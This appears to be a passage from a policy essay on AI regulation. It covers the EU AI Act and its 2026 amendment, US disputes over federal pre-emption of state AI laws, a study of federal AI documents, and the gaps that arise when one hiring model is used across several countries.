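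Rivalry makes each of these problems worse, because a country that cheated might gain a military or commercial lead. The American government's rejection of global governance makes a broad treaty unlikely for now. But rivals have managed narrower agreements, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Both had something to gain, and they could count the missiles. An AI agreement would need something equally easy to count, and computing power is probably the best candidate despite its faults.

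The objection about power is harder to answer with better measurement. A body that decides which models may exist could protect the leading companies from competition or fall under the control of one government. Altman and Pachocki themselves have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". Limits agreed among a few labs are hard to reconcile with that, especially if smaller competitors and poorer countries have no vote. But a race without limits could also concentrate power in whichever company or state wins. Publishing the limits, letting outsiders challenge them and keeping the inspectors separate from the people who set the rules would reduce the danger of abuse but not eliminate it.

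Governments could start with a duty to warn one another about serious incidents. Despite the Cold War, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. An AI version would need a definition of an incident that includes attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and a legal way to pass a report filed in California to the government whose systems are at risk. It would not need an agreed measure of intelligence or an inspector in every data centre.

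## Connecting the levels of government

A duty to warn other governments would connect authorities that now work separately. The EU's AI Act already connects some of them by dividing oversight between national authorities and the European Commission. It covers both hiring software and models that could help someone attack a power grid. In the United States, Congress and the states are still arguing over who should regulate AI developers.

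### One European law for both kinds of concern

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, making sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Companies may sell and use these only if they meet conditions on data quality, testing and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no special duties for the rest.

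Under separate rules for general-purpose models, developers must document their models, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A risk can count as systemic if it has a large effect only within the EU, which has 5–6% of the world's people, so it may still be a local concern.

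National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and legal, supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Each member state sends a representative to the European AI Board, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites researchers who describe the board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

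The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made this division depend partly on ownership. If one company or group builds both the model and the hiring tool, the AI Office alone supervises it. If an independent vendor builds the tool on someone else's model, national authorities supervise the vendor. They also supervise employers that use the tool, unless the employer belongs to the developer's group. There are exceptions, such as some tools that banks provide.

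One office can sensibly examine a model and a tool together when both come from the same company. But if the model's developer bought the tool's vendor, supervision would move from national authorities to the EU, even though nothing would have changed for the applicants.

The Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance publisher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the July amendment did not suspend these developers' duties.

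### Why the rules on hiring, credit and education will start late

The amendment postponed the duties for hiring, credit and education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and because countries were late in naming the national authorities that would check compliance. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities.

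Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticises the amendment for doing too little about it. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly allow more time. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the package for the opposite reason, because it saw the changes as a rollback of people's protections.

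Whether a delay helps applicants depends on how much better the rules work afterwards. Suppose a rushed start would prevent a fifth of wrongful rejections, while a start sixteen months later, with standards and trained inspectors, would prevent a third. After t months, the rushed start would have prevented t/5 months' worth of wrongful rejections and the later start (t − 16)/3. These are equal when t is 40, so the delay would prevent more wrongful rejections overall only after December 2029, and it would not help the people rejected in the meantime.

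An exemption for older systems makes this harder. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could start using an old design in 2031. A vendor might put off fixing a bias if the fix would count as a significant change. The campaigners therefore have the stronger criticism, although Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

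One change should help applicants by letting companies that build or use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data would do. The companies must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The American lender that Coots and colleagues studied had to guess its applicants' race from names and neighbourhoods. A European lender could now avoid such guessing, but the amendment doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

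### Military and security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, a part of the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the recital describes international law as more suitable for military AI. But there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so there is little international law to regulate military AI.

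The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so an AI system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when an army uses it, according to the recital reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX. The AI Office might therefore test a model's civilian version thoroughly but have no power over the same model in a military command system, where a failure could do far more harm.

A post on Verfassungsblog, a legal site, adds that national security is hard to separate from public security. Software that searches for a suspected bomber might count as either, depending on whether the police or an intelligence service runs it. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to call it national security.

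### What risk categories can miss

A law based on risk categories can miss a harmful use that nobody thought to list. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and apply the systemic-risk rules to models below the computing threshold, but it first has to notice the problem. Categories can also be too broad. A tool that ranks twenty applicants a year and one that ranks millions both count as high-risk, though the amendment lets smaller companies use simpler paperwork.

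Checking each system separately also misses systemic rejection, which can happen even when every employer's tool complies with the Act.

Weighing risks against benefits to decide which risks are acceptable also raises a moral objection. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest American developers to hire outside verifiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the verifiers' benchmark as precautions strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who get few of the benefits may bear much of the risk, and the benchmark doesn't depend on whether they accept it.

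Regulators still need a way to sort cases because they can't inspect every ranking program. The AI Act shows that a law can combine risk categories with bans that apply regardless of benefit. Its categories would work better if regulators also had to look for harm across systems and add new uses to them quickly.

### The American dispute over pre-emption

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly displaced state AI laws, but the administration had tried other methods. A December 2025 executive order set up the Justice Department's task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC disputes that an agency or a president can override state law this way, according to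 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In March, the White House asked Congress for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people use their products unlawfully. The law would still let local authorities decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). Local control over data centre locations is sensible, but the ban on state penalties is more troubling because it might protect the developer of a biased hiring tool whenever an employer made the final decision.

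Much of the dispute is about whether a federal rule should be a minimum or a maximum. States may be stricter than a federal minimum but not a federal maximum. For example, if Congress required companies to report serious AI incidents within seven days, a state could shorten the deadline to three days only if the federal rule were a minimum.

| | State deadline | With a federal minimum | With a federal maximum |
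|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| California | 15 days | 7 days | 15 days |
| A state with no rule | None | 7 days | None |

A uniform federal standard sets both a minimum and a maximum, so the deadline would be seven days in every state. A ban on state rules without a federal standard sets a maximum but no minimum. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill.

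The main House proposals have moved towards a minimum. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, while letting them regulate its use (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping.

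Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the employers and banks that use AI. Trahan's rewrite would also preserve stricter state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

Obernolte had not agreed to the rewrite by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the rewrite's chances. But if the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

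A federal minimum raises the practical question of who decides which law is stricter. A state might require a report within three days but only after an injury, while the federal rule might allow seven days but also cover break-ins that hurt nobody. Neither law would be stricter overall. Comparing the laws duty by duty would solve this, and a developer would then report injuries within three days and break-ins within seven.

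Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national standard because state rules can conflict. He gives the example, reported by Keith, of laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they could use to do it. Such a conflict is a good reason to override a state rule that makes another law impossible to obey, but a shorter deadline doesn't create one. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum seems better because it would let states respond to new dangers in the meantime, unless Congress can keep its own rules up to date.

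### What federal documents cover

The American federal government has already written a great deal about AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents, with activity up to 20 January 2026. It used a language model's ratings of how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors. A document had good coverage of a subject if it described specific measures, usually in at least several sentences.

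| Subject | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| National security sector | 415 | 282 (68%) |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 (33%) |
| Finance and insurance sector | 93 | 36 (39%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 (43%) |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 (5%) |

Fewer federal documents mention discrimination than dangerous capabilities, but those that do are more likely to contain specific measures. Federal attention therefore does not simply favour global concerns over local ones. Very few documents mention environmental harm, which includes AI's contribution to a global problem, or contain specific measures to address it.

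Hung and colleagues then compared coverage with the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. For a rating v and a share of documents c, the difference is:

difference = (v − 1)/4 − c

Here c is the share of documents about a risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud (v = 5), but only 20% of the documents about fraud mention finance, so the difference is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. To combine a sector's 24 differences, the researchers squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large differences more weight. Finance had the largest mismatch. When they also counted how detailed the documents were, finance and health care scored worst.

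These scores don't show that banks and hospitals are unregulated. The archive leaves out most general laws that don't mention AI, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and both sectors have many such laws. A bill that never passed counts as much as an important executive order. The difference for fraud in finance would reach zero only if every document about fraud mentioned finance, which isn't a sensible goal. The people who chose the language model had compared models with human reviewers on only six documents.

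The study is more useful for showing where detail is missing. Hung and colleagues found that some cybersecurity documents call for departments to coordinate without assigning responsibility to any of them. Even if such a plan mentions every level of government, the work may not get done.

### Eight requirements for connecting the levels

Before anyone can stop a harm, somebody must have the job, learn about the harm and be able to act. The people already harmed also need a way to put things right. Together with the failures in earlier cases, this leads to eight requirements:

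1. Each harm needs a named lead authority and a backup.
2. Every place needs the same minimum standards, with room for stricter ones.
3. Developers must pass information about their models down to the companies that build tools on them, and those companies must pass it on to deployers. A vendor can't correct a fault it doesn't know about.
4. Deployers must pass incident reports and outcome data up.
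5. Every authority needs enough money and skilled staff to use what it receives.
6. Individuals need remedies of their own, since a fine paid to a government doesn't give a rejected applicant a job or lost wages.
7. Someone must oversee the uses that the main law exempts, such as military ones.
8. Authorities need a rule for moving a matter to another level, with a deadline for the answer.

These measures depend on one another. For example, an authority with no engineers will not find a fault described in the long documents that developers send it.

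### One model in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer sells access to a general-purpose model. An independent Irish vendor builds a hiring tool on it and sells the tool to employers in Germany, Poland and the United States. The model runs in a data centre outside a small American town, where residents complain about noise and electricity bills. The model is also very good at breaking into computers, and a European defence ministry uses it. As of December 2026, each of the eight requirements has a gap.

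| Requirement | Gap | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Named lead | Several authorities could investigate the vendor, and several offices share the town's problems | Officials refer complaints to one another |
| Minimum standards | The EU's high-risk duties have not started, and American duties vary by state | The vendor tests the tool for some customers but not for others |
| Information down | The EU's minimum list doesn't name bias tests | The vendor's file describes the model without comparing age groups |
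| Data up | Nobody collects results from all three countries | Each country's gap looks like chance |
| Money and staff | The law asks for adequate resources without setting an amount | An authority has a file on the tool but has never run it |
| Individual remedies | Applicants' rights depend on where they live | Two people with the same complaint get different answers |
| Exempt uses | The AI Act excludes the defence ministry's use | Test reports cover only the civilian version |
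| Moving a matter | The EU's referral rule stops at its borders | An American employer keeps using a tool that Germany has restricted |

The information gap begins with the developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' abilities and limits. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's size, its licence and where its training data came from. The vendor could receive everything on that list without learning that the model favours younger candidates, as most of the models tested by Bone and colleagues did.

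From December 2027 the vendor and the developer must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor needs. The vendor should use that agreement to ask for test results by age, sex and ethnic group. If the developer breaks its duties, the vendor can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But the vendor has to identify itself, and it might hesitate to accuse the company whose model its product depends on.

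Results also need to go in the other direction. Suppose that in each of the three countries the tool selects 80 of 200 younger applicants and 67 of 200 older ones. The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, and z is about −1.3, so each country could attribute the gap to chance. If Germany and Poland combine their figures, z is about −1.9, just short of significance. Adding the American figures brings z to about −2.3, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but no authority has the power to collect all three sets of figures.

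Who receives an incident report also depends on who owns the vendor. An independent vendor will have to report a serious incident to the country where it happened, which might be Poland. If the Californian developer buys the vendor, the report will go to the AI Office, which must then inform the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which might be Ireland. The European Union's amendment doesn't name the Polish authority as a recipient. The EU could easily require a copy for every country where people were harmed.

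Under the amendment, national equality bodies can ask the market surveillance authority for documents about a tool, and the authority must get them from the vendor or employer if necessary. An applicant who complains to an equality body might therefore benefit from evidence she could not obtain herself.

Her own rights are weaker. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but she probably can't use it before December 2027, when the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk take effect. The Act provides no compensation, so she would have to seek it under discrimination or data-protection law. An American applicant for the same job might have Colorado's right to a human review, or a claim like the one against Workday, or neither.

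The town's problem is different because the AI Act covers only the model, while the noise and the electricity bills come from the building. A county may approve the site, a state agency may license the turbines and a utility regulator may set electricity prices. Residents could attend three hearings and hear at each one that other agencies are responsible for the rest of their complaints. A single state office could take all the complaints and give residents one coordinated answer, even if the other agencies kept their powers.

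In the EU, at least, the AI Office is clearly in charge of overseeing the cyber abilities, and it can demand tests and fine the developer. California has its reporting law. But neither the EU nor California has to tell the other what it learns, so each might hold only part of the evidence of the same danger. The defence ministry's use needs a separate overseer, perhaps a parliamentary committee whose members may see secret documents. That committee should be able to read the AI Office's results even if it can't share its own.

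The amendment has a rule for moving a matter between levels. If a national authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the Act, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. Four months may be acceptable for a dispute about a hiring tool, but it is much too long for a cyberattack. If the office refuses, the national authority can't take over, because only the AI Office supervises these companies. The authority can act only against employers and other outside users.

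Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. The amendment includes a similar commitment for the AI Office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but neither provision sets an amount. Adequacy would be better judged by whether the authority can run the hiring tool itself and check the vendor's results.

### The costs of duplication and delay

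If several authorities check the same tool, the vendor has to pay for some of the repetition. Repeating a test can be worth the money, however, because any one test may miss a fault. Suppose a hiring tool has a bias that will do €5 million of harm, a test costs €200,000, and each authority has a 30% chance of missing the bias. If their chances of missing it are independent, the value of each additional test is:

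| Test | Chance that it is the first to find the bias | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | €3.5 million |
| Second | 21% | €1.05 million |
| Third | 6.3% | €315,000 |
| Fourth | 1.9% | €95,000 |

Three tests are worth running and a fourth is not. But if all the authorities use the same method on the same data, they will probably miss the same bias, and even the second test may not be worth running. Authorities should therefore share forms and evidence but keep some of their tests different. The amendment partly supports this by letting deployers reuse parts of a data-protection assessment when they assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights.

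Industry estimates of the cost of differing rules should be read with caution. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster use of AI, and the whole figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument about small companies is more convincing, since a firm with ten employees can't easily follow fifty sets of rules.

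The effects of delay are harder to measure. Hung and colleagues found that several of the federal measures they studied took over a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. Leading AI companies release new models much faster than that. Waiting can also make it harder to agree on a common rule, because states keep passing different laws. A lawyer quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

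Legislators can reduce the delay by setting the aims in a statute and letting an agency update the technical details. For urgent dangers, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or use of a frontier model based on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. A mistaken suspension might cost the developer several weeks of sales, but if the secretary had to wait for a full investigation, the developer might already have released the model's weights, which could not be undone.
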